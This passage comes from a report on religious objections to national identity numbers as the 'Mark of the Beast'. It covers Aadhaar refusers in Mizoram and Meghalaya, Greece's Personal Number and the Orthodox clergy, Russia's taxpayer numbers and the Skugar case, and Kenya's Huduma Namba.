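The refusals continued when the state began collecting biometrics in 2014. In September officials reported that at least 3,481 people in Vairengte, a town on the border with Assam, had refused on religious grounds, according to Business Standard's *More than 3,000 people in Vairengte reject BME* (2014). The same people had stayed out of the 2011 census.

Lalzirliana, a high school headmaster in Aizawl, became chairman of Mizos Against Biometric Enrolment. He told Northeast Now that he had ignored his worries at first. Hmingtei, a government stenographer who said God had given her a vision, then convinced him that the Bible forbade enrolment. He left the Presbyterian Church because it encouraged its members to enrol. He argued that Christians should avoid enrolment as Hindus avoid beef and Muslims avoid pork.

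The group taught that people who enrolled would become the beast's instruments and were "doomed for hell", as Hmar reported. It did not think that India or Aadhaar was itself the beast. Beverly Butcher had reasoned similarly about his employer's hand scanner. Unlike Butcher, Lalzirliana's group also expected God to draw the borders of a sovereign land for all the Mizo tribes, so refusing India's number may have expressed national feeling as well as fear of damnation.

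About 100 government employees took early retirement rather than link their records to Aadhaar. When its members risked losing their food rations, the group wrote to the National Legal Services Authority, with copies to the president and the law minister. The state's food department replied that the members were still getting their rations. The group promised not to enrol if the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar, and not to go to court either.

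The fear then spread to the measles-rubella vaccine when a campaign backed by the World Health Organization reached Mizoram. The group warned that the injections would implant a chip and called this "the beginning of universal marking", according to Northeast Now. State officials answered that the vaccine had nothing to do with the number of the beast. In Nalzawl, a village in western Mizoram where families from nearby settlements who feared Aadhaar had been gathering, the parents of more than 20 children refused to have them vaccinated. People made similar claims about COVID-19 vaccines a few years later.

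Vaccination matches the passage much less closely than Aadhaar does, because it involves no number and doesn't control purchases. But the group already believed that official programmes from outside the state were preparing the way for the beast, and a campaign that looked compulsory and put something into children's bodies fitted that belief. The reported refusals were few and came from people who had already rejected Aadhaar, so they do not show that the rumour lowered vaccination across Mizoram.

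### How many people refused

News reports gave very different figures for how many people refused in 2010. NDTV reported around 3,000 people when the census deadline passed at the end of June, while other reports counted families. The table compares these figures with Mizoram's 2011 population of 1,097,206, assuming five people per family.

| Date | Reported refusers | Source | Share of population |
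|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | 1,355 families | The Assam Tribune | about 0.6% |
| End of June 2010 | around 3,000 people | NDTV | 0.3% |
| July 2010 | about 1,000 families | Governance Now | about 0.5% |
| 2010 | about 7,000 people | Open | 0.6% |
| September 2014 | 3,481 people in Vairengte alone | Business Standard | 0.3% |
| About 2018 | 100,000 people, as claimed by the campaigners | Northeast Now | 9.1% |

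The figures for 2010 are closer than they appear. If the 1,355 families averaged five people each, they totalled about 6,800, close to the 7,000 reported in Open. The lower figure of 3,000 may leave out children, since officials planned to issue the cards only to adults, or it may be too low. Four years later, a single town had more than 3,000 refusers. By every count from officials or reporters, fewer than one person in a hundred refused.

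The campaigners' figure of 100,000 is not credible. Aadhaar coverage in Mizoram rose from 79.88 per cent in September 2017 to 94.15 per cent in February 2018, according to India TV's *Over 94 per cent people in Mizoram now have Aadhaar cards* (2018). That left roughly 65,000 to 70,000 people, including babies, without a number for any reason. State officials said some people who had earlier refused on religious grounds were enrolling. Most of the people without a number in September 2017 had one five months later, which suggests that they had been slow to enrol or had dropped their objections under pressure.

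### Meghalaya's mixed movement

Far fewer people had enrolled in Meghalaya. Scroll.in's *For Meghalaya group who believe Aadhaar is the mark of the devil* put coverage at 23.2 per cent in September 2018. That figure was probably some months old, because the chief minister had given 23.42 per cent, or 756,529 people, in April, according to The Morung Express' *Aadhaar enrolment in Meghalaya at 23.42%*. ThePrint reported 29 per cent in September, using UIDAI data. Either figure was among the lowest in India.

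The opposition came from the Meghalaya Peoples Committee on Aadhaar, an alliance of student and civil-society groups. In October 2017 it drafted a letter in English and Khasi, a local language, for people who had enrolled and wanted UIDAI to delete their data. More than 1,500 people sent it. In the letter, which did not mention religion, the signatories withdrew their consent to data sharing and said that officials had misled or coerced them by warning them that they would lose their rights.

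Kyrsoibor Pyrtuh, a Presbyterian pastor, was one of the organisers. He told Scroll.in that people in Meghalaya worried about privacy, as other Indians did, but that there was also a "religious angle" because many of them believed in the prophecy of a number on the forehead. He said privacy "also encompassed belief after all". In one of its two affidavits to the Supreme Court, the committee compared needing a single number for every transaction to being marked by the devil. A member could sign the letter without having a view on Revelation, so Pyrtuh could join the campaign without taking the position that Mizoram's Presbyterian Synod had condemned.

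The Khasi Students' Union, an alliance member that represents one of the state's indigenous peoples, objected that Aadhaar was open to too many people, whereas religious objectors fear that it will exclude those who refuse it. The union's general secretary, Donald Thabah, complained that anyone could get an Aadhaar number, citizen or not, and that it helped illegal migrants from Bangladesh and Nepal open bank accounts and collect subsidies. The union feared that newcomers were changing the state's population, and The Quint's *Campaign to opt out of Aadhaar in Meghalaya* also reported concern about voting rights for non-natives.

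### How much religion explains

Meghalaya's low enrolment was due in large part to its own government. The state, like neighbouring Assam, "resisted popularising" Aadhaar, according to The Wire's *UIDAI kicks off reinvigorated Aadhaar push*. The Morung Express' *Meghalaya CM says he is yet to enroll for Aadhaar* reported that registration resumed only in June 2017 and that the chief minister had still not enrolled late that year. He told the central government that illegal immigration made his state a special case, according to Scroll.in. Business Standard's *Over 1,000 in Meghalaya want to opt out of Aadhaar* reported that only 463,058 people, or 14.3 per cent of the target population, had Aadhaar numbers by mid-October 2017.

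Christian belief alone clearly does not produce low enrolment. Most people in Assam are not Christian, but its coverage was even lower, at about 7 per cent in 2017 and 11 per cent in September 2018, because its government had stopped enrolment while it updated a register of citizens. Migration still shapes policy there. In June 2026 Assam's cabinet restricted enrolment for people over 18, with a temporary exemption for some tribal and other communities (Verma, 2026, *Why Assam Has Restricted Aadhaar Enrolment For People Above 18 Years?*). Mizoram is overwhelmingly Christian and had the most visible campaign based on the Mark, yet it had passed 94 per cent by early 2018.

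In August 2020 people in Meghalaya were reportedly queuing for two or three nights to enrol, while Pyrtuh's committee asked officials to suspend enrolment because of the pandemic, according to The Morung Express' *Demands for suspension of Aadhaar enrolment in Meghalaya*. Coverage reached 62.56 per cent in June 2022, as The Morung Express' *Aadhaar saturation lowest in Nagaland* reported, and 84.04 per cent in February 2026. About four-fifths of the 2018 shortfall has gone, so people who refused outright because of their faith can account for no more than the remaining fifth, and probably much less.

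Many of those still without a number are small children. In April 2025 close to 600,000 people in Meghalaya had not enrolled, and an official blamed "apathy", according to The Week's *Close to 6 lakh people in Meghalaya don't have Aadhaar* (2025). Only about 37,000 children under five had numbers then, while UIDAI (2023) had estimated that the state had 238,850 children of that age. Around 200,000 of the unenrolled, or a third, were therefore probably too young to have refused to enrol.

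These figures set an upper limit on how many people persistently refused Aadhaar for religious reasons, but they don't measure religious unease. Someone who feared the Mark but enrolled to keep a child's scholarship is counted as a willing user. The fear may also have made it easier for politicians to oppose Aadhaar over concerns about migration. No survey appears to have asked people in Meghalaya why they didn't enroll, so the size of either effect is unknown.

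### The Supreme Court and John Abraham

In 2018 a Christian named John Abraham asked the Supreme Court to exempt him and his family from Aadhaar as conscientious objectors. St Xavier's College in Bombay had refused to admit his son, Isaac, who had no Aadhaar number. Abraham based his objection on his own study of the Bible. According to NDTV's *Cannot apply for Aadhaar, devoted Christian tells Supreme Court*, he did not speak for other Christians or dispute Aadhaar's benefits to the country. Outlook's *In The Supreme Court, A 'Devoted Christian', Quoting The Bible, Seeks Exemption* reported that his petition described Aadhaar as a biometric ID resembling the one Revelation warns of, and said that some interpreters identify the beast with modern political power. He also argued in the petition that nobody could go about everyday life without the number, according to Scroll.in's *Aadhaar impinges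 upon fundamental right to follow religious faith*.

The five judges told Abraham's lawyer, Sanjay Hegde, that the dispute was a legal one and that they would stay out of its "religious angle", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supreme Court stays away from religious side of Aadhaar*. Justice DY Chandrachud asked whether a person's conscience could also excuse him from paying taxes, and Hegde did not answer. Legislatures sometimes grant such exemptions, as the US Congress did for the Amish.

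The American judges in Butcher's case also avoided theological questions, but they asked whether his employer could accommodate him. The Indian judges could have asked whether exempting a few sincere objectors would harm Aadhaar, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in the case about the Hutterites' photographs.

On September 26, 2018, the court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act. The majority found that the system's design did not create a surveillance state. According to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, the majority let the government keep requiring the number for subsidies and tax returns, but struck down compulsory links to bank accounts, mobile phones and school admissions, along with a section that allowed companies to demand the number. SFLC.in's *Key Highlights of the Aadhaar Judgment* notes that Chandrachud dissented and would have rejected the whole scheme.

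The judgment removed some features that had alarmed religious objectors, for reasons unrelated to religion. A person could again open a bank account without Aadhaar, and the ruling on school admissions addressed something close to Abraham's complaint. But the judges did not mention the Meghalaya committee's affidavits. Pyrtuh said the court "should have said something, negative or positive". The committee saw "partial relief" in a passage about leaving the scheme, but anyone who left would lose government subsidies. The tax rule mattered less in Meghalaya, where tribal residents pay no income tax.

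### The refusers' position now

Official assurances have not always protected people without Aadhaar. In 2017, the year before the ruling, the central government told states not to remove eligible families from ration lists for lacking a number, according to Scroll.in's *Don't deny food benefits to those without Aadhaar or unlinked ration cards*. Highland Post's *Fringe group blocked during march on Secretariat against Aadhaar* reported that people in Meghalaya without a number later could not get rations or student scholarships. The Awaken India Movement, a group better known for opposing vaccines, organized the march it covered. In September 2024 the group rallied in Shillong, the state capital, against Aadhaar and "medical interventions", according to Northeast Live's *Meghalaya* (2024).

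In a lawsuit over scholarships, the Meghalaya High Court issued an interim order in July 2025 requiring officials to accept a voter card, passport or tax card from anyone "unable or unwilling" to produce an Aadhaar number, according to The Week's *Meghalaya HC says Aadhaar not sole ID to get benefits* (2025). The court's order (Meghalaya High Court, 2025) shows that the petitioner relied on a 2017 government notice exempting the state's residents, not on religion. The order still lets religious objectors get the same service without the number. They do not have to prove that they are sincere, because the order covers unwillingness of any kind.

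In Mizoram, live Aadhaar numbers now equal 98.44 per cent of the projected population, leaving a gap of about 20,000 people. This gap is a poor guide to how many people still refuse Aadhaar, because UIDAI counts people by the address on their record even if they live elsewhere, and several states exceed 100 per cent. Mizoram's gap in March 2024 was about 24,000, based on figures in UIDAI's *State/UT wise Aadhaar Saturation* (2024), yet a year earlier about 38,500 children under five had no number. Older age groups must therefore have had more numbers than people, and this surplus could easily hide several thousand adults who refuse.

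Officials in Mizoram have become more accommodating since 2011. The Indian Awaaz's *Mizoram Aims to Become First State to Complete Census 2027* (2026) reports that in October 2026, while preparing for the next census, they said nobody should have to give an Aadhaar number if they did not want to. A month earlier, the state's chief electoral officer, Garima Gupta, had visited the Delete Church, a small religious community in the east whose members refused to join the electoral roll. Prokerala's *'Delete Church' members tell Mizoram CEO they don't wish to enrol* (2026) reports that they received her warmly and told her that registering was incompatible with their beliefs. The report does not connect their refusal to Aadhaar or the Mark.

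National policy may soon change which identity document causes problems for religious objectors. On October 30, 2026, central government minister Rajiv Ranjan Singh told a Delhi workshop that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, according to a Governance Now commentary on linking welfare to voter cards. This link would help people like Kapzuala, who refused a UID number but carried a voter card. But it would put the Delete Church in the position Aadhaar refusers have been in.

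## Orthodox objections to identity numbers in Greece and eastern Europe

The Greek clergy disagree about a new national identifier called the Personal Number. The bishops who govern the Orthodox Church, to which most Greeks belong, have accepted it, but the monks of Mount Athos want it to be optional, and some bishops have encouraged protests against the cards that carry it. In Mizoram, by contrast, the largest church told its members to cooperate with the state, and those who refused Aadhaar had to defy the church or leave it. Russia had a dispute like Greece's around 2000. Russia and several neighbouring countries let people avoid at least part of the system they objected to.

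### How the Personal Number works

Greeks have long had separate numbers for tax, social security and identity cards, kept in registers that often disagree. In the Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection's *ΠΡΟΣΩΠΙΚΟΣ ΑΡΙΘΜΟΣ* (2025), a slide presentation dated June 2, officials estimated that more than two million living people needed at least one correction to their basic details. Hundreds of thousands appeared to be in the same register more than once. Officials expected a single number to help fix these errors and to give the state its first consistent picture of each citizen, which opponents fear.

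Greece's Personal Number has 12 characters: three letters or digits followed by the person's existing nine-digit tax number. Applicants choose two of the first three characters, and the system generates the other as a check character, which helps catch typing mistakes. Somebody worried about sixes could therefore keep them out of the two chosen characters, but not out of the tax number. According to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Issuing of Personal Number*, the state issues the number only once and cannot modify it.

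Applications opened in June 2025, and the government planned to start printing the number on new identity cards that summer. It first intended to assign numbers automatically from September 5 to anybody who had not applied. It then gave people until November 5 to choose their two characters, according to Proto Thema's *Personal Number* (2025). Parapolitika reported that automatic assignment would begin on November 6 and that the state had issued more than 1.3 million numbers by late summer. Only the early figures give some indication of how willing people were to have a number, because later ones include people who received one without applying.

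Objectors in Greece cannot stop the state from assigning them a Personal Number, but many can put off carrying it. Greeks over the age of 12 must hold an identity card, and the new card has a chip containing the holder's photograph, two fingerprints, family and municipal details and Personal Number, according to To Vima. The old blue cards stopped working as travel documents on August 3, 2026, and public offices will refuse them from September 2027. To Vima reported that people who already had a new-style card without the number could keep it until it expired.

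### Mount Athos and the Holy Synod

Mount Athos is a self-governing peninsula of twenty monasteries in northern Greece, and its monks have great moral authority among Orthodox Christians. In August 2024 their governing body, the Holy Community, asked the minister of digital governance whether the office in charge of the new register could keep people's data secure. It sent another letter on April 14, 2025, signed on behalf of all twenty monasteries. *Athonite Holy Community appeals to Greek authorities over digital ID system* (Union of Orthodox Journalists, 2025) contains the full text.

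The monks objected that the number would stay the same for life and that officials could link it to a great deal of personal data in one system. They also said that no European Union directive required it, and asked the minister to let each citizen decide. They did not mention Revelation, the Antichrist or 666. The organisers of Meghalaya's campaign to delete Aadhaar data had also left religion out of their letter. The monks' motives may still have been religious, since people writing to a minister have good reason to choose arguments the minister can accept.

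On June 13, 2025, however, the Permanent Holy Synod, the committee that runs the Church of Greece between meetings of all its bishops, announced after a briefing from the church's legal service that the Personal Number gave no ground for a theological reservation or a complaint about constitutional freedoms. Proto Thema's *The Holy Synod on the Personal Number* (2025) gives the Synod's two reasons. Public offices would still ask people for their names and birth details, so they would not identify anybody by the number alone. The number would also gradually replace people's existing identity card, tax and social security numbers.

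The second reason depends on what "replace" means. Tasos Oikonomopoulos, an MP for the small religious-conservative party Niki, denies that the old numbers are going away. In a parliamentary question, ΝΙΚΗ's *Υποχρεωτική αναγραφή του Προσωπικού Αριθμού στα Ειδικά Δελτία Ταυτότητας Υπηρεσιακής Χρήσης* (2026), he described the Personal Number as a common key for matching records in different public registers. The government's plans support both descriptions. Citizens would have to quote only one number, but the ministry was also preparing software to match it to the numbers each branch of government uses.

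Even if the old numbers did disappear, the change would affect privacy, because officials can combine records more easily when every register uses the same number. The Synod's argument is more convincing as theology, because if a nine-digit tax number is not the Mark of the Beast, it is hard to see how adding three characters to the front could make it the Mark.

Metropolitan Nektarios, the bishop of Corfu, wrote to the Synod to protest. OrthoChristian's *Greek bishop challenges Holy Synod's approval of national personal ID number* (2025) quotes him accusing the Synod of "profound theological failure". He thought it had treated the number as an administrative change and overlooked the possibility of universal control, the loss of human dignity and the threat to freedom of conscience. He also argued that only the full assembly of bishops, not a small committee, had the right to settle such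 a major question.

His procedural complaint has some basis. In September 2023 the Synod promised to refer the new identity cards to an extraordinary session of all the bishops, according to OrthoChristian's *Greek Synod* (2023). The card and the number are legally distinct, but the number now appears on the card.

Elder Parthenios, the abbot of St Paul's Monastery on Mount Athos, went much further in August 2025. In a recorded message to his followers, he called Greece's personal ID number "demonic" and said that the scheme came from Masonic lodges and that "we're in the years of the Apocalypse", according to OrthoChristian's *Elder Parthenios of Mt. Athos warns against Greece's personal ID number system* (2025). He expected the authorities to abolish cash next and eventually to demand that people accept "the seal". He therefore treated the number as a precursor to the seal, but he still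 wanted people to refuse it now.

The Holy Community's letter and Abbot Parthenios's message came from the same monasteries and became public within five months of each other. A government could meet the letter's request by making the number optional. It is less clear what would satisfy Parthenios, who also objected to the Church being directed by officials who were not "spiritual people".

### What the Synod used to say

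In 1997 the church asked the Greek government not to ratify the Schengen agreement, which removed border checks between European countries, because it would introduce passports with barcodes. Parliament narrowly ratified it after public rallies, Christianity Today reported in 2000. In 2023 two dozen Orthodox associations opposing the new identity cards cited Synod decisions from 1993, 1997 and 1998. They also quoted a November 2010 Synod statement on a proposed "Citizen's Card", according to OrthoChristian's *Greek Orthodox associations oppose new digital IDs* (2023). The Synod had required that the card not contain the number 666 "in any way, visible or invisible", and that it not violate personal liberties.

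The Synod can claim that its 2025 decision is consistent with these conditions, because it found that the Personal Number met both. Its opponents reply that the number violates personal liberties. They also cannot easily confirm that the first condition is met, because nobody can tell what a chip contains by looking at it. Parthenios complained about "an identity card whose contents we don't know". Officials have published a list of the contents, but people can rely on it only if they trust the officials.

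Even so, the Synod's tone changed a great deal. In its September 2023 statement, it attributed some of the objections to "para-religious notions" that were not purely Orthodox, and complained that talk of a "New World Order" portrayed the elected government as an instrument of the Antichrist. It left the courts to decide whether the cards were legal.

Four priests and two lawyers asked the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, to scrap the electronic identity cards, according to Proto Thema's *Greek Orthodox Priests appeal to Supreme Court against new RFID-chip IDs* (2018). In 2019 the court rejected arguments based on religious conscience, personality and personal data. But it struck out a provision that would have let people use the card directly for online government services, because no law provided for that use.

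Many of the objectors give more weight to the monk Paisios of Mount Athos (1924–1994) than to the Synod. The Patriarchate of Constantinople declared him a saint in 2015. He was already famous in Greece as a spiritual adviser when he wrote the short text *Signs of the Times – 666* in 1987. He warned that a convenient and secure computer system concealed a worldwide dictatorship under the Antichrist, and that identity cards would prepare people to accept the Antichrist's seal.

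Paisios also attacked clergy who told believers that accepting such things did no harm as long as they kept their faith inwardly. He argued that the Apostle Peter had denied Christ only outwardly, and that this was still a denial. He added that Christians already carry a seal, received with holy oil at baptism, and that anyone who accepts the Antichrist's seal renounces it. The associations that protested in 2023 appealed to the legacy of the "venerable and holy Elders who advised us not to receive any such identity". A saint's warning has an advantage over a committee's decision because the Synod cannot revise it as it can its own rulings.

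### Names, persons and the digital state

These objectors worry about more than the number 666. Some think that a state which identifies people by number is replacing the name they received at baptism. That name is usually a saint's, and the priest uses it when giving communion and praying for the person. During Russia's dispute over taxpayer numbers in 2000, the Russian church's Synod told the government that many Christians considered it unworthy to ask the state for "some new 'name' in the form of a number".

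This fear has a basis in Revelation. In chapter 13 the number stands for the beast's name, and in chapter 14 the faithful have God's name written on their foreheads. On this reading, any number that served as a person's name could be suspect, whatever its digits. The Greek Synod's first reason, that offices would still ask for names, directly addresses this fear, but the explanation that a barcode's guard bars are not sixes does not.

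Metropolitan Nektarios based a broader objection on the Orthodox teaching that a human being is, in his words, "a person, unique and unrepeatable", made in the image of God. He feared that a system that recorded everything about people would reduce them to things to administer and lead to "invisible slavery". Parthenios told his followers, "We're not atoms". The Greek word for atom also means an individual, and Orthodox writers often contrast the isolated individual with the person, who exists in relation to God and other people.

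Nektarios was concerned about what officials would do once they could follow each citizen through every register. An administrator could reply that a unique number distinguishes each person from everybody else, but this would not address his objection, because he was not worried that officials would confuse one citizen with another.

In 2023 the associations described this as surrendering "our God-given freedom to the digital state". They expected electronic cards and government apps to allow round-the-clock monitoring, and thought that whoever held the data could predict and then control people's behaviour. A civil-liberties group could make the same argument without mentioning God. The Greek card does not track location, and storing two fingerprints on a chip does not by itself allow monitoring. Using the same number in many registers does make it easier to profile someone, though that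 also depends on who has access and whether the system records their searches.

Protesters voiced a mix of these concerns. About 5,000 people rallied in Thessaloniki in September 2023, and VOA reported that most opponents of the cards were deeply religious. Police counted 2,500 at a rally in Athens that month, where common slogans were "No to electronic slavery" and "democracy has referendums, fascism decrees", according to TRT World's *Thousands rally in Greece as anger mounts against biometric ID cards*. One marcher there, Dionysis Alexopoulos, said he did not want anyone to use his personal data.

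Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis responded by telling his cabinet that the cards would not contain "any chips or cameras or listening devices". He may have meant a tracking chip, but the new card does have a chip. People who already suspected the government of hiding something could see from the card's official description that he was wrong.

### Soldiers, passports and a rally in 2026

The dispute reached the armed forces in March 2026, when a ministerial decision required soldiers' new service cards to show the Personal Number on the front. The rule covered conscripts and military students as well as career personnel. In the Hellenic Parliament's *Υποχρεωτική* (2026), Nikolaos Papadopoulos, an MP, told the defence minister that many soldiers were refusing the number for reasons of conscience. He warned that experienced personnel might leave in large numbers and asked for an estimate of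 how many would refuse, but gave no estimate himself.

In July the Metropolitan of Kythira published extracts from an appeal by a group of armed forces personnel who had sought his pastoral help over the cards, according to Ορθόδοξος Τύπος's *Σεβ. Κυθήρων* (2026). Some soldiers clearly objected on religious grounds, but the evidence does not show whether there were dozens of them or thousands.

Oikonomopoulos took up the soldiers' case in August without mentioning religion. He pointed out that a service card already shows its own unique number and the soldier's military registration number, and asked which task required a third. He wanted soldiers to be able to get a card without the Personal Number and suffer no penalty. This fallback would give them the same service without the number they object to, and it looks easy to provide, since the army already identifies its members by other numbers.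 It would not satisfy somebody who objected to having a Personal Number at all.

Later that month, Μήλας and Σφακιανάκη (2026) proposed a more ambitious alternative in *O Π.Α. πρέπει οπωσδήποτε να καταργηθεί!*, published in a newspaper that supports the objectors. They called the number a tool of exclusion and argued that public registers could communicate without it. The idea is technically reasonable. Austria, for instance, gives each person a different identifier in each branch of government, so offices in different branches cannot match their files simply by comparing numbers. Such a design could somewhat reassure objectors who fear a single key to their lives, but it still identifies people by number and gives each person several.

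As the August deadline for travelling on old cards approached, dozens of other opponents queued outside the police headquarters in the northern city of Kozani to apply for passports instead, some from 5 a.m., To Vima reported. A few weeks earlier, the newspaper had reported that passport applicants now needed the new identity card. If police enforce that rule, opponents will not be able to avoid the card this way for long. Greek passports also have a chip with fingerprints, so the people in the queue were probably not objecting to chips in general. They may have been avoiding the Personal Number, or the card that many clergy had warned them about.

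On September 27, clergy and lay people marched in central Athens with crucifixes, icons and banners, according to iefimerida.gr's *Συγκέντρωση διαμαρτυρίας για τις νέες ταυτότητες χθες στην Αθήνα* (2026). *ΑΞΙΟΣ Ο ΠΑΠΑ-ΔΙΩΤΗΣ!*, published in Eleftheri Ora, a newspaper that backs the protesters, put their number in the thousands. Their placards read "No to the numbering of man", "No to digital surveillance files" and "No to the number of the beast". Speakers criticised people who stayed passive about what they called the *charagma*, the Greek word for the Mark in Revelation. The newspaper also criticised the Church of Greece for keeping silent.

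By the middle of 2026 about 3.79 million people had the new card, fewer than half of those who needed it. To Vima attributed the slow start to difficulty getting appointments, worries about surveillance, and people waiting until the Personal Number was in place so that they would not need a second card. Demand rose sharply after 2025, when the number was already in use, and police stations in the big cities had no free appointments for months. The approaching deadline may explain much of that rise, but the stations would not have been so busy if a large share of Greeks had been determined to avoid the number.

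In 2023 the Metropolitan of Kythira cited a poll in which 87 per cent opposed the cards. This figure is sometimes used to suggest wider opposition, but it is weak evidence because the respondents were people at a Christian gathering in northern Greece. A better test of opposition will come in September 2027, when people who refuse the new card will have no valid identity card.

### Russia's taxpayer number

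Russia's government adopted rules for a national register of taxpayers in March 1999, giving each person a 12-digit number. People had to apply for the number on a form with a barcode. Many Orthodox believers feared that the barcode contained 666 and that the number would replace their baptismal names. Some priests refused communion to parishioners who had completed the form, and several parishes decided that their employees would not apply, according to Christianity Today. One leading campaigner was Archimandrite Tikhon Shevkunov, the head of a Moscow monastery, whose website had a page called "Schengen Zone" on the dangers of barcodes.

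The Russian church's Holy Synod responded on March 7, 2000. It argued, in a passage quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Tamara SKUGAR and Others v Russia* (2009), that the church fathers understood the Mark as a sign that somebody had deliberately renounced Christ. St John Chrysostom, a late fourth-century bishop, had written that the Mark would go to people who chose to believe in the beast because of his false miracles. The Synod reasoned that a technical procedure, such as one at a tax office, could not by itself bring about such a renunciation, so nobody could take the Mark by accident, and it called the contrary belief a superstition.

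This is close to the reassurance that Paisios had condemned thirteen years earlier. Both he and the Russian bishops thought the real danger was renouncing Christ, but they disagreed over whether someone could do so unintentionally, through an outward act. Beverly Butcher, the miner who refused the hand scanner, shared Paisios's view.

The Synod criticised the priests withholding communion, but it also asked the government to reconsider and to set up another way of keeping records for people wary of the numbers. Sergei Chapnin, the editor of an Orthodox internet magazine, thought the bishops had given the fear too much prominence. He argued that believing in the magic of numbers was an occult attitude, common among the recent converts who made up most of the church.

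The authorities then made several concessions. The tax ministry said it had no plans for barcoded cards and would issue plain certificates. It prepared a special questionnaire for Orthodox believers, which a council of the church's bishops approved in August 2000. In February 2001 the church's theological commission concluded that accepting or rejecting a number was neither a sin nor a religious question. Tax officials later quoted this conclusion to people who continued to object.

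In July 2003 Russia's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint that taxpayer numbers violated freedom of religion. The court said that any troubling sequence of digits was a coincidence, and that the law did not prevent officials from changing a number if a taxpayer's beliefs required it. A change would help someone who had found 666 in their number, but not someone who objected to having any number.

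A law of July 2006 made the broadest concession. It has let people who are not registered as self-employed entrepreneurs leave the number off their tax documents, without explaining why, if they give their name, date and place of birth, address, passport details and citizenship instead. The tax office still keeps a number for them internally.

The European court's account does not give the number of people who used these options, so their effect on the protest is hard to judge. By February 2013 the dispute had moved from the tax number to electronic documents in general. That month the church's bishops adopted a new position on electronic records, asking the state not to force anyone to accept such identifiers and to provide an alternative for those who refused.

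### Skugar v. Russia

Three women in Tarko-Sale, a town in north-western Siberia, asked their tax inspectorate to cancel their taxpayer numbers, which they called "a forerunner of the mark of the Antichrist". Tamara Skugar, Lidiya Dzyuba and Aleksandra Gavrutenko, born between 1936 and 1944, were willing to pay their taxes, and pointed out that the Russian tax system had worked without personal numbers before 1994. Officials answered that the number was only an account number and did not replace anyone's Christian name. The women lost in two Russian courts in 2004 and took their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

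Seven judges unanimously declared the women's application inadmissible on December 3, 2009, though they did not doubt the women's sincerity. They noted that the church's Synod read the Bible differently, but held that no legal or logical argument could defeat a believer's assertion that a practice was part of their religious duty. American judges later took the same approach when Butcher's pastor disagreed.

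The women lost because the judges found that Russia had not interfered with their religion. The tax law applied to everyone equally and had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. The state had created the numbers automatically and had never required the women to apply for them or use them. The judges concluded that the women were objecting only to the numbers' existence. Quoting the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Bowen v. Roy*, they compared this to objecting to the "size or color of the Government's filing cabinets".

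Vsevolod Chaplin, a senior official of the Moscow Patriarchate, had said in 2000 that automatic numbers would relieve Christians of part of the moral burden, because they would not have to apply. But these three women believed that by numbering them automatically, the state had marked them without their knowledge and so cut them off from the Orthodox Church. Automatic numbering also removed their best legal argument, because a person who does not have to do anything cannot easily show that the state compelled them.

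The judges also reasoned that all entries in a database must follow the same model, and that administration would suffer if individuals could add or remove information at will. This reasoning is less convincing. Alberta had given technical reasons for refusing the Hutterites an exemption, but the Strasbourg judges cited no evidence that deleting three numbers would harm Russia's tax system. They did not need any because they had found no interference, and so did not have to weigh the burden of an exemption, as a US court does when an employee asks for an accommodation.

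Greek objectors would face the same reasoning if they challenged the automatic assignment of the Personal Number, but they would have a somewhat stronger case against having to use it. Greece's 2025 decree makes the number a compulsory part of verifying identity in dealings with public bodies, according to Oikonomopoulos, and Greeks must go to a police station to get a card that displays it. By contrast, the women in Tarko-Sale could live without quoting their numbers. But the Strasbourg judges also relied on the principle that a neutral law applying to everyone does not normally interfere with religion, and the Greek rules are just as neutral.

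### Cards without chips and paper passports

Other governments in the region have let people choose an identity card without a chip. In Serbia, applicants do not have to give a religious reason for choosing this card, but they cannot use it to sign documents electronically. Romania has kept a simple card without a chip alongside its electronic one.

The cards without a chip suit people who fear that the chip could track them or hold hidden contents. They help much less with the fear of being numbered, because both countries print a personal identification number on these cards too. A Serbian believer who shared Nektarios's worry about a single key to every register would have the same worry about either version.

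Ukraine has made concessions on both taxpayer numbers and identity cards. Its tax law lets people who refuse a taxpayer number because of their religious beliefs use their passport details instead, once they have notified the tax office and had a note made in the passport. When the country replaced its paper internal passport booklet with a plastic card containing a chip, some people wanted to keep the booklet. In September 2018 the Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an applicant to whom the migration service had refused a booklet. This was a model case, which lower courts follow in similar disputes.

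After the ruling, Ukrainians still had to sue to get a booklet, because the procedure the government set up in 2019 issued them only to people who had won a court judgment. This requires a lawyer or the confidence to go to court alone, whereas Serbians who dislike chips can simply ask for a card without one. The number of booklets issued this way therefore probably understates how many Ukrainians would have preferred one. It would also be a poor measure of religious objection, because the court's judgment helps people who distrust state databases for any reason.

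## National digital IDs in Kenya, Rwanda, Namibia and Fiji

About four in five Kenyans are Christian, but they belong to many churches, so no group of bishops can rule on an identity number for most of them, the way the Holy Synod tried to in Greece. When President Uhuru Kenyatta launched a new number in April 2019, preachers, bishops and a senior civil servant publicly gave their own interpretations of Revelation 13.

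### From Huduma Namba to Maisha Namba

Kenyatta's government called the number Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". Daniel Mungai, a Pentecostal lay preacher in Nairobi, told Religion News Service that it was "the journey towards the mark of the beast" and that outside forces were driving it. Benjamin Mutungi, a Pentecostal pastor, expected the government to keep upgrading the number until it became a microchip in people's hands or foreheads. Both men saw the number as a precursor to the mark, but Mutungi thought there was no need to worry yet. He would tell people to "rise up" only when officials started on their foreheads, so nobody who shared his view had a reason to refuse the number in 2019.

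Leaflets linked to Pentecostal groups appeared in Mombasa and elsewhere, and went much further. One, in Swahili, warned Muslims, Christians, Hindus and pagans that anyone who got the number would part from their creator and never be forgiven.

Kenyatta said he was shocked, asked how the devil came into "a process of identification", and warned church leaders not to mislead their congregations. Karanja Kibicho, the top civil servant at the interior ministry, argued that people must die and be resurrected before they can get the number of the beast. This was a poor argument, because in Revelation 13 people need the mark to buy and sell, which they do while alive.

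Some clergy also defended the number. Nyabuto Marube, an evangelical pastor, thought his Pentecostal colleagues were reading too much into the Bible. Nairobi News' *Here is Bishop Wanjiru's take on Huduma Namba* reports that Bishop Wanjiru told her Nairobi congregation the number would not be put on the hand or the forehead, then asked everybody who would register to wave at her. PC Biaksiama had made the same point about Aadhaar in Mizoram. This point answers the leaflets, which treated the number as damning in itself, but not Mutungi, who already agreed that nothing had been put on anyone's forehead.

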